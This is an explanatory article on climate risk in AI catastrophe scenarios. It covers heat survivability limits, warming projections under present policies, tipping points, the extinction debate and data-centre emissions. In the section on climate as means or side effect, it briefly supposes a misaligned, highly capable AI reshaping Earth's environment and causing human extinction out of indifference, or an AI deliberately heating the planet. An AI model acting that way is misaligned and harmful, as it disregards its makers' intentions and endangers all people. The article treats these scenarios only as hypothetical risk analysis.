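# Climate change in AI catastrophe scenarios, and how environmental harm from AI compares with harm from human emissions

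## What would make the Earth unlivable, and how such risks are compared

Research on environmental catastrophe involving artificial intelligence (AI) combines climate science with the study of extreme risks to humanity. The main questions are whether AI could ruin the environment people depend on, and whether that is a larger danger than the warming that will result from governments' policies on human emissions. The proposed mechanisms differ enormously in scale. Data centres run partly on fossil fuel today, and their emissions can be calculated from the right records. Conjectures about much larger harms involve industries run by machines, or misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Human emissions have already changed the climate. Forster, Walsh and colleagues found in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) that human-caused warming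 since 1850–1900 reached 1.37°C in 2025.

In this section, a region, or the whole Earth, is unlivable if it cannot keep people alive without artificial shelter, cooling or food production. People can still survive in an unlivable place. Antarctica already meets the definition, and a few thousand people work there on imported food and fuel. Survival in such places depends largely on who can pay for the life support and whether it breaks down.

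### Heat

Heat sets the most exact limit. A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose all of it. In hot weather, sweating removes most of this heat, but it cools less in damper air. The wet-bulb temperature reflects this effect. It is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach, measured by a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb and air blowing past. Air at 35°C and 100% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, and air at 45°C and 50% humidity has roughly the same wet-bulb temperature.

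Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argued that nobody can survive long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. The body's core stays near 37°C, and the skin must stay at 35°C or below to carry heat away from it. Above that wet-bulb temperature, even soaked skin in a strong wind loses no heat, and the core warms towards a lethal 42–43°C. Getting used to the heat does not help, because the limit comes from thermodynamics.

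In weather data for 1999–2008, the highest wet-bulb temperatures on Earth were 30–31°C, about 5°C below the 35°C limit. In their climate model, that peak rose by only 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than higher latitudes. At that rate, about 7°C of global warming would push small zones past the limit. At 11–12°C, those zones would include the places where most people live today. Fuller climate models have since lowered the estimate of when this would begin. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, wet-bulb temperatures of 35°C could appear around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3–4°C of global warming.

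The 35°C limit also overstates what people can bear, because it assumes someone naked, drenched and resting in the shade in a gale-force wind. In the first laboratory test, *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022), volunteers lost control of their body temperature at about 30.6°C wet-bulb in humid heat, according to *Why not 35 C*, and at even lower wet-bulb temperatures in hot, dry air. *How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) gives the equivalent for a healthy young adult as an air temperature of 39.5°C at 50% humidity.

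Those experiments located the onset of uncompensable heat stress, when core temperature climbs without levelling off. This begins some way short of death. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) raised the humidity step by step around 12 volunteers and found the turning point at about 32.3°C wet-bulb. They then brought the same people back for up to nine hours in conditions above and below it. At 33.7°C, core temperatures were on course for heat stroke within 10 hours. At 30.9°C they still rose slowly, but would have taken more than a day to get there. The length of exposure therefore matters as much as the threshold, and a cool night can prevent deaths by interrupting the exposure.

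Survival limits also depend on age. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts the modelled limit at 25.8–34.1°C wet-bulb for young adults and 21.9–33.7°C for older ones. The limits are lowest in dry heat, where people cannot sweat fast enough to take full advantage of the dry air. Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues used such a model to examine six heatwaves, from Seville in 2003 to Mecca and Bangkok in 2024. None came near 35°C wet-bulb, yet all six passed the survivable limit for older people in direct sun, according to Australian National University's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026). In Larkana, Pakistan, in 2015, six hours in full sun would have killed people aged 18 to 35 as well, according to Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026). Most people found shade or water, and Larkana is still inhabited. Because the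 limits are computed for an unprotected body, they can show who is in danger but cannot predict how many will die.

The same caution applies to projections. Stanford University's *Study maps extreme heat risks for older adults* (2026) summarises work by Qinqin Kong and Eran Bendavid, who combined age-specific limits with climate and population forecasts. Each further degree of warming exposes roughly a billion more people to at least 180 hours of uncompensable heat a year. At 3°C, 1.5 billion of those exposed would be in India, China, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Qatar's whole population would also be exposed, but Qatar can afford to cool its buildings, unlike much of rural Bangladesh. Sherwood and Huber also pointed out that air conditioning does nothing for outdoor workers or most livestock, and that relying on it makes every power failure life-threatening.

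### Food, water and air

A region can import food when its harvest fails, so local crop failure kills on a large scale only where money or trade fails as well. If harvests failed worldwide, there would be nobody to buy from. The most closely studied example is nuclear war, where smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the estimates. Xia and colleagues calculated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, while Reisner and colleagues expected less soot and milder effects. Greenhouse warming does not block sunlight and damages harvests more slowly, but the nuclear case shows that billions could starve even if no place were too hot for people to survive. Water shortages would also kill largely through hunger, since farming accounts for about 70% of the fresh water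 that people withdraw.

Making the air unbreathable would be much harder. Oxygen makes up 21% of the atmosphere, and burning all known fossil fuel deposits would lower that by a fraction of a percentage point. Carbon dioxide becomes immediately dangerous to breathe at around 40,000 parts per million, more than 90 times today's level, and only a kind of industry that doesn't exist today could raise it that high.

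### Regional loss, collapse and extinction

Sherwood and Huber thought that 10°C of warming might nearly halve the Earth's habitable land. That would be an unprecedented disaster, but about half the land would remain habitable. Comparisons of these risks therefore need to distinguish losing some regions from losing the whole planet, and mass death from human extinction.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or sets civilisation back worldwide, without causing extinction. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, suggest the death of 10% of humanity as a rough marker, which today means more than 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Societal collapse can be either, depending on whether the survivors ever recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes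 that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, across every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) objects to the word "existential" because what counts as humanity's potential depends on one's values. His stronger objection is that the philosopher Toby Ord showed that climate change would leave part of the Earth habitable and treated that as evidence about extinction, which is a separate question. Survivors on the remaining land would still have to get through the wars, epidemics and failed harvests that drove them there. Kemp is right that the physical limits bound only the direct damage. But he concedes that nobody has a reliable method for tracing the indirect damage to extinction, so his objection makes the risk more uncertain but doesn't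 show that it is high.

### From carbon dioxide to warming

Carbon dioxide warms the planet by slowing the escape of heat to space. Radiative forcing measures the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). For carbon dioxide a short formula, which Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published in 1998, comes close to the full calculation:

F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C is the current concentration, C₀ the concentration before industry, and ln the natural logarithm. The *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, gives 425.6 ppm for 2025 and 278.3 ppm for 1750, so F = 5.35 × ln(1.529), or about 2.27 W/m². NOAA's longer formula, which includes quick adjustments in clouds and air temperature, yields 2.37 W/m². Either figure is about 1% of the 240 W/m² of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Because of the logarithm, every doubling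 of the concentration adds the same amount, about 3.7 W/m², whether it starts from 300 or 600 ppm.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. On a logarithmic scale, the world has come 61% of the way to a doubling. If the concentration stayed at its 2025 level, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause about 1.8°C of warming, or 1.2–3.1°C across the very likely range. The upper end matters most for catastrophe. Kemp puts the chance of 4.5°C or more per doubling at 18%, which looks high compared with the IPCC's ranges.

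Warming per tonne is a more useful measure for judging a single power station or a whole industry. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* gives a figure of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. Warming rises almost linearly with total emissions because two opposing effects nearly cancel. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it. Forster and colleagues list emissions of about 43 billion tonnes for 2025, enough to add 0.02°C. A new source that emitted a billion tonnes every year for a century would add 0.045°C.

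Abrupt changes could push warming above a straight-line estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2019 model by Schneider and colleagues in which banks of low cloud break up at about 1,300 ppm, adding 8°C. At 3°C of warming per doubling, that concentration alone implies 6.7°C, so the total would approach 15°C, past the point at which Sherwood and Huber expected lethal heat to reach most of humanity. This is a single model, and its developers stressed how uncertain it is.

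A still more extreme case is the runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate. A planet normally sheds extra heat by warming and radiating more. In a very hot, moist atmosphere this stops working, because water vapour blocks radiation from below and only the upper air can radiate to space, at a rate that no longer rises with surface temperature. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that the most such an atmosphere can radiate is 282 W/m². A planet that absorbs more than this keeps heating up. The Earth absorbs 240 W/m², which is 42 W/m² below the limit.

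Greenhouse gases trap heat but do not add to incoming sunlight, so they could use up that margin only indirectly, through the effects of warming on clouds, ice and water vapour. Waste heat, which any use of energy releases, reduces the margin directly, watt for watt. Kemp reports that the IPCC saw virtually no chance of human activity setting off a runaway greenhouse effect, though he thinks newer cloud models make this less certain. The question hardly matters for human survival, because people would die at a small fraction of the warming needed to boil the sea.

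### Climate as means, side effect or risk factor

In one kind of AI catastrophe scenario, a person or an AI system deliberately heats the planet to harm people. Gases that could do this exist, but the intention and industrial capacity to do it are conjecture.

Environmental damage can also be a side effect. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a highly capable, misaligned system that modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own reasons, and causes human extinction out of indifference. The warming from an ordinary data centre's emissions is also a side effect, though on a vastly smaller scale.

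Climate change can also act as a risk factor, making a catastrophe from another cause more likely, whether or not it is catastrophic itself. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain that this deserves separate treatment because risk depends on both a hazard and vulnerability to it, and much early work on global catastrophe looked only at the hazard. Kemp gives the example of the Maya city of Caracol, which came through one drought with few signs of breakdown but fell into lasting crisis during another of similar severity, when war and inequality had already divided it. Similarly, a hotter world might be less able to handle dangerous AI.

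AI can also contribute to a climate catastrophe. Kemp describes a speculative scenario set in 2075, at 4°C of warming, in which energy-intensive machine learning has increased demand for power and AI-made disinformation has inflamed politics. Governments try to cool the planet artificially, but a nuclear war knocks out the cooling system, and temperatures soar as the survivors emerge. The scenario ends with disease and hunger. No single step kills everyone, and AI contributes to two of the steps without pursuing a goal of its own.

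### What would happen without the AI?

Kemp's scenario also shows why "AI versus humans" is a poor way to divide the blame. People decide to build data centres, utilities choose the gas turbines that power them, and governments grant the permits, so the resulting carbon dioxide is human emissions by any ordinary accounting. Arnscheidt and colleagues similarly argue that fossil fuel use in general has several causes at once: a few companies extract the fuels, an economic system makes the extraction profitable, and billions of people with limited choices buy the energy.

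A counterfactual test compares what happens with the AI to what would have happened without it, which avoids having to blame a single cause. When a utility builds a gas plant for a data centre, the plant's emissions count as added if the utility would otherwise have built nothing, but not if a factory would have bought the same electricity. Emissions that AI helps to avoid are subtracted from the total. If a misaligned system remade the planet, the damage would clearly count as added, because nobody would have remade it otherwise.

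When climate change is only a risk factor in an AI catastrophe, the test needs a second step. Imagining the world without the AI removes the whole catastrophe, so it doesn't show how much climate change contributed. The second step is to ask what the same AI would have done in a cooler, calmer world. Neither alternative world can be observed. For emissions, at least, the warming expected under current government policies is a reasonable stand-in.

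## Human emissions on present policies

The present-policy path is the emissions and warming expected if governments keep their current policies. Researchers have studied it far more closely than any AI scenario, and it is the baseline for comparing the other scenarios.

In 2025 people released greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 5.5 billion, according to the Emissions Gap Report that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published on 21 October 2026. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces its summary. Most of the total is carbon dioxide itself. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 43.3 billion tonnes of it for 2026. Fossil fuels, including those that power data centres, account for 38.2 billion tonnes, and deforestation and other changes in land use account for the rest. Katz-Rosene's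 *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026) notes that this total is a record, even though fossil emissions fell by 0.4%. They fell partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies.

Total carbon dioxide emissions are high but have nearly stopped growing. They rose by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Steady emissions still cause warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade, and they expect it to pass 1.5°C in about four years. Single years can be hotter. According to the *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) from WMO, the UN's weather agency, January to September 2026 averaged about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level. An El Niño, a natural phase in which the Pacific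 releases heat from the ocean, has strengthened since August.

### Projections for 2100

Under present policies, UNEP estimates a 66% chance that warming will stay below 2.8°C through 2100, as Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. News reports often mistakenly give 2.8°C as a forecast. There is a one in ten chance of more than 3.4°C, and temperatures would still be rising in 2100. An earlier UN report, from September 2026, gave a median of about 2.6°C under current policies, according to ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach*. The two figures are compatible because warming has only a 50% chance of staying below the median.

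Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, gives a similar central estimate of 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2–3.4°C. The two sets of projections are also fairly close for scenarios in which governments do more.

| Warming in 2100 if governments... | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| keep present policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
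| meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |
| cut emissions as fast as is still feasible | 1.5°C, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C | 1.2–1.3°C, after a peak near 1.7°C |

The pledges for 2030 and 2035 would therefore make little difference, and most of the improvement depends on long-term promises or on cuts that no large group of countries has begun. UNEP's fastest path requires emissions to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, while the pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

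These projections have improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the world was heading for around 4°C, according to Dawn. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* records a fall in the present-policy figure from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between the 2024 and 2025 editions, partly because of changes in method, but the figure has not changed since. Projected warming with pledges has risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the new edition, attributes this rise mainly to the United States' retreat from climate policy.

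Down To Earth's *UN report warns world has entered ‘uncharted territory’* describes a more pessimistic reading of national plans, a UN assessment from December 2025 that put warming later this century at 2.4–3.9°C. Katz-Rosene also notes that carbon dioxide emissions are running slightly above even the "High" path in the newest set of scenarios for climate models. The paths have barely separated yet, so this is weak evidence about 2100, but it does make a rapid decline less safe to assume.

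### How soon policy changes the temperature

The warming caused by each tonne of carbon dioxide can be used to estimate roughly when policy makes a difference. If emissions stay at 43 billion tonnes a year, the world will emit another 3,225 billion tonnes by 2100. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that adds 1.45°C to the 1.37°C of warming in 2025. The total, 2.82°C, is close to the published projections.

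In a strong-action scenario, emissions fall in a straight line to zero in 2050, and machines and new forests then remove 320 billion tonnes by 2100. UNEP's fastest path needs about that much removal over the century, which UNEP doubts is achievable.

| Year | Emissions stay level | Emissions reach zero in 2050 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1.66°C | 1.57°C | about 0.1°C |
| 2060 | 2.05°C | 1.58°C | about 0.5°C |
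| 2100 | 2.82°C | 1.47°C | about 1.4°C |

Cutting emissions hard today would lower the temperature in 2040 by no more than an El Niño can change it from one year to the next. A government that made those cuts would have trouble showing its voters any effect on the weather for 15 years. By 2100, the difference would be as large as all the warming people have caused so far.

This arithmetic covers only carbon dioxide, so the early figures are probably too low on both paths. At the current rate, warming would reach about 1.8°C by 2040. Cleaner air partly explains that rate, because sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and used to mask some of the warming. Cuts in methane, a powerful gas that lasts only about a decade in the air, could widen the gap between the paths sooner. Full climate models still show much the same pattern. In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, a middle path and the lowest path both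 averaged about 1.5°C over 2021–2040. The middle path then reached 2.0°C at mid-century and 2.7°C over 2081–2100, compared with 1.6°C and 1.4°C on the lowest path.

UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the present rate would add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and raise the eventual peak in global warming by around 0.1°C.

### The chance of much higher warming

Future temperatures would be uncertain even if we knew future emissions exactly. If emissions stay level, the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne gives 2.2°C to 3.4°C of warming in 2100, the same range that Climate Action Tracker reports.

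The risk of catastrophe depends on how quickly the odds shrink above 3.4°C, but UNEP's published odds stop there. UNEP gives an even chance of passing 2.6°C, a one-in-three chance of passing 2.8°C and a one-in-ten chance of passing 3.4°C. A log-normal curve, which has a longer tail on the hot side, fits these points well. Extended further, it gives about a 2% chance of more than 4°C by 2100 and roughly a 0.1% chance of more than 5°C. These last two figures are extrapolations, and a curve with a fatter tail would fit the three points almost as well. They also assume that policies stay as they are, and the odds would be worse if the world went back to coal.

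The year 2100 is an arbitrary cutoff for projections. About 48% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air, and every 7.8 billion tonnes that stays raises the concentration by one part per million, so constant emissions would raise it to roughly 625 ppm by 2100. If the concentration then stayed there, carbon dioxide alone would eventually warm the planet by 3.5°C at the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, and by 5.8°C at the top of its very likely range. Warming of 4–6°C is therefore much more plausible over several centuries than within this one. Reaching it would require people to keep emitting throughout, because the concentration slowly falls once emissions stop.

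Carbon feedbacks could raise the total, because a warmer world releases carbon that soils and forests now hold. The main worry is permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north. The IPCC's central estimate is that thawing permafrost will release about 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming, with a range of 11–150 billion. That would add only about 0.03°C of further warming per degree, or 0.07°C at the upper end. Forests may matter more from year to year. The Global Carbon Budget reports that the land's uptake of carbon weakened severely during the El Niño of 2023–24 and then recovered, and projects that this year's El Niño will affect it again. A permanent weakening would mean more warming from the same emissions.

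### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if warming stops. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster.

David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the evidence for tipping points in 16 parts of the climate system and estimated the warming that would trigger each. Their estimates are about 1.5°C for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and tropical coral reefs, 3.5°C for dieback of the Amazon forest, and 4°C for collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and keeps north-western Europe mild. The ranges are very wide, running from 1.4°C to 8°C for the Atlantic circulation.

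Jakob Deutloff, Hermann Held and Timothy Lenton (2025) estimated the probability of crossing these thresholds by sampling them many times in a simple climate model. On an intermediate emissions path close to present policies, the chance of triggering a tipping point averaged 62% across the 16. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined runs of detailed climate models that continue past 2100. The northern part of the Atlantic circulation shut down in 70% of the high-emission runs, 37% of the intermediate ones and 25% of the low ones. The models share many assumptions, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the same figures from independent measurements would be.

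Passing a threshold is likely on present policies, but it wouldn't necessarily cause runaway warming. Most of these systems do damage in ways other than raising the global temperature. The Greenland ice sheet would take thousands of years to melt, and West Antarctica at least several centuries. Their melting would flood coasts slowly enough for people to move, though at enormous cost. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation could take only decades. It would cool Europe, shift the tropical rains that feed hundreds of millions of people, and slightly lower the average global temperature. Deutloff and colleagues found that carbon from the Amazon and permafrost raised the chance of further tipping only modestly. The sudden loss of rain matters more to the risk of a global catastrophe than the extra fraction of a degree of warming.

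### Life at about 3°C

Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among the impacts of climate change at today's temperatures. Compared with 1.5°C of warming, 2°C would more than double the share of people exposed to extreme heat and destroy 99% of coral reefs instead of at least 70%, according to UNEP figures reported by Dawn. Warming of about 2.6°C would threaten food production, water supplies and some communities' ability to get insurance, according to Borenstein (2026), in *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’*.

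The best-known estimate of heat exposure on present policies comes from *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (2023), by Timothy Lenton and colleagues. They mapped where people have historically lived by average temperature and found that very few have lived where the yearly average exceeds 29°C. Places that hot today are mostly around the Sahara. At 2.7°C of warming, about 2 billion people, or 22% of a projected 9.5 billion, would live in such heat, including more than 600 million in India and more than 300 million in Nigeria. Holding warming to 1.5°C would cut the global total to roughly a fifth of what it would be at 2.7°C.

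Such places are livable, since people live in them now. The measure counts how many people would have to adapt to conditions that only small populations have faced before, not how many would leave or die.

In *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025) estimated how warming affects food production, using harvest records for six staple crops in 12,658 regions. The records include farmers who had already adjusted to hotter places, so the estimates account for real adaptation. Each degree of global warming cut production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Warming from today's temperature to 3°C would therefore reduce it by about 7% of recommended consumption. The world as a whole could absorb such a loss because roughly a third of its crop calories feed animals, but poor households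 that spend half their income on grain could not.

Estimates of displacement are less certain. For the World Bank's *Groundswell* project, Viviane Clement and colleagues (2021) modelled movement within countries across six developing regions as people leave places with less water, poorer harvests or land lost to the sea. They projected between 44 million and 216 million internal migrants by 2050, depending on emissions and on how unequal development is. These figures are for a year when warming will be nearer 2°C than 3°C, and they leave out people who cross borders or flee sudden disasters. The model also provides little information about people too poor to move, who may be the worst off.

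### Life at 4–6°C

Far fewer studies cover these temperatures, and most of those stop at 4°C or slightly above. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues (2023) applied the laboratory limits on heat tolerance to climate projections. They found that at 4°C of warming, heat in Hodeidah, a Yemeni port of about 700,000 people, would exceed those limits on around 300 days a year. The city would be unlivable without artificial cooling.

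Average harvests would keep falling. If Hultgren's estimate scales linearly up to 5°C, the loss from today's level would be about 16% of recommended calories. The greater danger, which this average doesn't show, is that several exporting regions fail in the same year. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) calculated the chance that the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87% of the maize traded worldwide, would all lose more than a tenth of their crop at once. They found that the chance in any year is virtually zero today, but would be 7% at 2°C and 86% at 4°C. Their model assumes that farmers don't adopt new varieties or move their fields, so it overstates the losses. Even so, the rise is steep enough that the problem would still be serious after a good deal of adaptation.

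In *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*, Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) used records from 40 countries to estimate deaths from temperature itself. On a very high emissions path, with more than 4°C of warming by 2100, they project that heat would cause about 73 additional deaths a year per 100,000 people, after subtracting the deaths that milder winters prevent and allowing for the better protection that higher incomes bring. In a population of 10 billion, that is about 7 million deaths a year, or 0.07% of the population, which would make heat one of the leading causes of death. To reach the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, heat would have to act through famine, war or the breakdown of states, which Carleton's method does not cover.

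At 6°C there is hardly any quantitative work on societies to report.

### Could carbon dioxide start a runaway greenhouse?

Given the lack of studies at 6°C and above, people could fear that warming might cause further warming until the oceans evaporate. For that to happen, the Earth would have to absorb more than about 282 W/m² of sunlight. It receives about 340 W/m² and now reflects 100, so warming would have to reduce that reflection to below 58.

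In their review *The runaway greenhouse* (2012), Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson thought that adding carbon dioxide probably could not cause a full runaway, even in principle. Goldblatt became less sure of this a year later, when his own calculations showed that a runaway state is physically possible under today's sun. He and his colleagues still judged that human emissions are probably too small to cause one.

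The most alarming result since then comes from Max Popp, Hauke Schmidt and Jochem Marotzke (2016). In their model, carbon dioxide at about 1,520 ppm tipped the climate into a "moist greenhouse", with a sea surface above 57°C. This state is less extreme than a runaway greenhouse and loses water to space slowly, but nobody could survive it unprotected. However, the simulated planet had no land, and its oceans carried no heat between regions.

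The Earth's past is a better test. The IPCC estimates that about 50 million years ago the air contained 1,150–2,500 ppm of carbon dioxide and the planet was 10–18°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The Earth kept its oceans, and although the sun was about half a per cent fainter then, that offset only a small part of the extra warming from such concentrations.

Present policies also won't bring carbon dioxide near these levels soon. At today's rate of emissions, if 48% kept staying in the air, it would take about 330 years to reach even 1,300 ppm, the level at which low clouds break up in one model. Weaker natural uptake would shorten that, but even if every tonne stayed in the air, it would take about 160 years. A runaway greenhouse started by carbon dioxide alone is therefore nearly ruled out.

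### The argument over extinction

Researchers also dispute whether warming could end humanity indirectly, without a runaway greenhouse effect. In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can answer this well because researchers have neglected the worst cases. They cite Florian Jehn and colleagues, who counted the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports and found that warming of 3°C or more gets less attention than its likelihood warrants. Kemp's group proposes studying how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could combine, and whether a hotter planet could prevent recovery from another disaster, such as nuclear war. They argue that it is prudent to study the worst outcomes because so much is at stake, though they do not claim that extinction is likely.

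Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied the same year that the literature had the opposite bias. Thousands of impact studies use scenarios in which the world burns several times as much coal as anyone now expects, and news coverage presents the results as the likely future. Kemp's group answered that high warming could occur without such emissions if climate sensitivity is high or feedbacks are strong.

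Both complaints have some merit. Researchers have often run the hottest scenarios, as the studies by Carleton and Tigchelaar illustrate, but mostly to calculate one kind of damage at a time. Hardly anyone has traced the effects of several kinds of damage through trade, politics and war, which is the work Kemp's group wanted.

Writers who rank threats to humanity's long-term future make the opposing case on extinction. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, concluded in its 2022 profile of climate change that warming is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, because large areas would remain habitable even at extreme temperatures. It gives more weight to indirect effects, such as a greater chance of war between major powers. In his report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), John Halstead built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over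 all time. His best guess for indirect existential risk was also on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. His reasons include the fact that mammals flourished when the Earth was hotter and his expectation that better farming will outpace the damage to crops.

Earlier warm periods are more reassuring about the physical climate than about how people would fare, because they took thousands of years or longer to develop and came before agriculture. Billions of people now depend on a few crops, grown in a climate that has been unusually steady for 10,000 years. This is mainly a reason to worry about mass death rather than extinction. Humans survived the last ice age as scattered bands of hunters, so the species does not need global agriculture to avoid extinction, though most people alive today need it to survive.

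A more general objection concerns numbers as small as Halstead's. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Halstead's 1 in 100,000 can be treated as the risk if his argument is sound. If there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 17,000. That is about six times his figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of error, which includes unknown unknowns such as a feedback missing from every model.

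This is a good reason not to trust any such estimate to within a few orders of magnitude. It doesn't make extinction likely, since the result depends on two assumed numbers, and the same correction raises every other small risk as well. To raise the estimate much further, Kemp and those who agree with him would need a mechanism that kills people in Patagonia, Scandinavia and Siberia as surely as in the Indus valley, and none has been found in the studies so far. A global catastrophe would require much less. At 4°C, a few bad harvests in a row across the main exporting countries might be enough if governments responded by blocking exports.

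## Emissions added by AI's electricity use, applications and economic effects

AI could make such harvest failures more likely by adding to the warming on the present-policy path. Lynn Kaack and colleagues (2022) divided AI's effects on emissions into three groups, and much later work uses the same division. The first is emissions from the electricity and hardware that computing requires. The second is the effect of AI applications on other industries, where they can lower emissions, for example by balancing a power grid, or raise them, for example by finding oil. The third is the effect on the wider economy, which AI could make grow faster, and a bigger economy tends to burn more fuel. Researchers can estimate the emissions from computing fairly well. The emissions from faster growth are much less certain but could be many times larger.

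### Data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Consumption by centres built for AI rose by 50%. The IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, raises the projection to about 1,000 TWh, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The IEA also expects consumption by AI-focused centres to triple between 2025 and 2030,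 which implies they will then use slightly more than half of all data-centre electricity.

The IEA estimates that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold each year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. Total consumption has still risen because more people use AI and they use it for more demanding tasks. Generating video or running agents on long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

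Generating a kilowatt-hour releases about 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide on average worldwide. At that rate, the yearly emissions from 1,000 TWh would be

1,000 billion kWh × 0.45 kg per kWh = 450 million tonnes

This is about one and a half times what the United Kingdom emits, and 1% of the world's 43.3 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, each year of such emissions would warm the planet by 0.0002°C. If they continued from 2030 to 2100, they would add 0.014°C, or 0.009–0.020°C across the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne. That is about a hundredth of the 1.45°C that world emissions would add if they stayed level.

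The true figure for electricity is probably lower. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That implies emissions of roughly 175 million tonnes today, which would reach about 300 million in 2030 with the 70% rise that Kitson reports. In addition, nearly half of the electricity will go to data centres that have little to do with AI.

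Including manufacturing raises the estimate, because making chips, servers and buildings also releases carbon dioxide. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, collected estimates of data-centre emissions around 2020, which ranged from 38 to 330 million tonnes, largely depending on whether they included manufacturing. They assume manufacturing accounts for about two thirds of the energy used. If it accounts for the same share of emissions, the estimated warming by 2100 triples to about 0.04°C.

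Demand could also keep growing after 2030. If data centres used 10,000 TWh a year for 70 years, and the power were no cleaner than today's, they would add 0.14°C of warming. That annual use is nearly a third of the electricity the world is likely to use in 2030. The added warming would be about a tenth of what emissions would cause if they stayed level.

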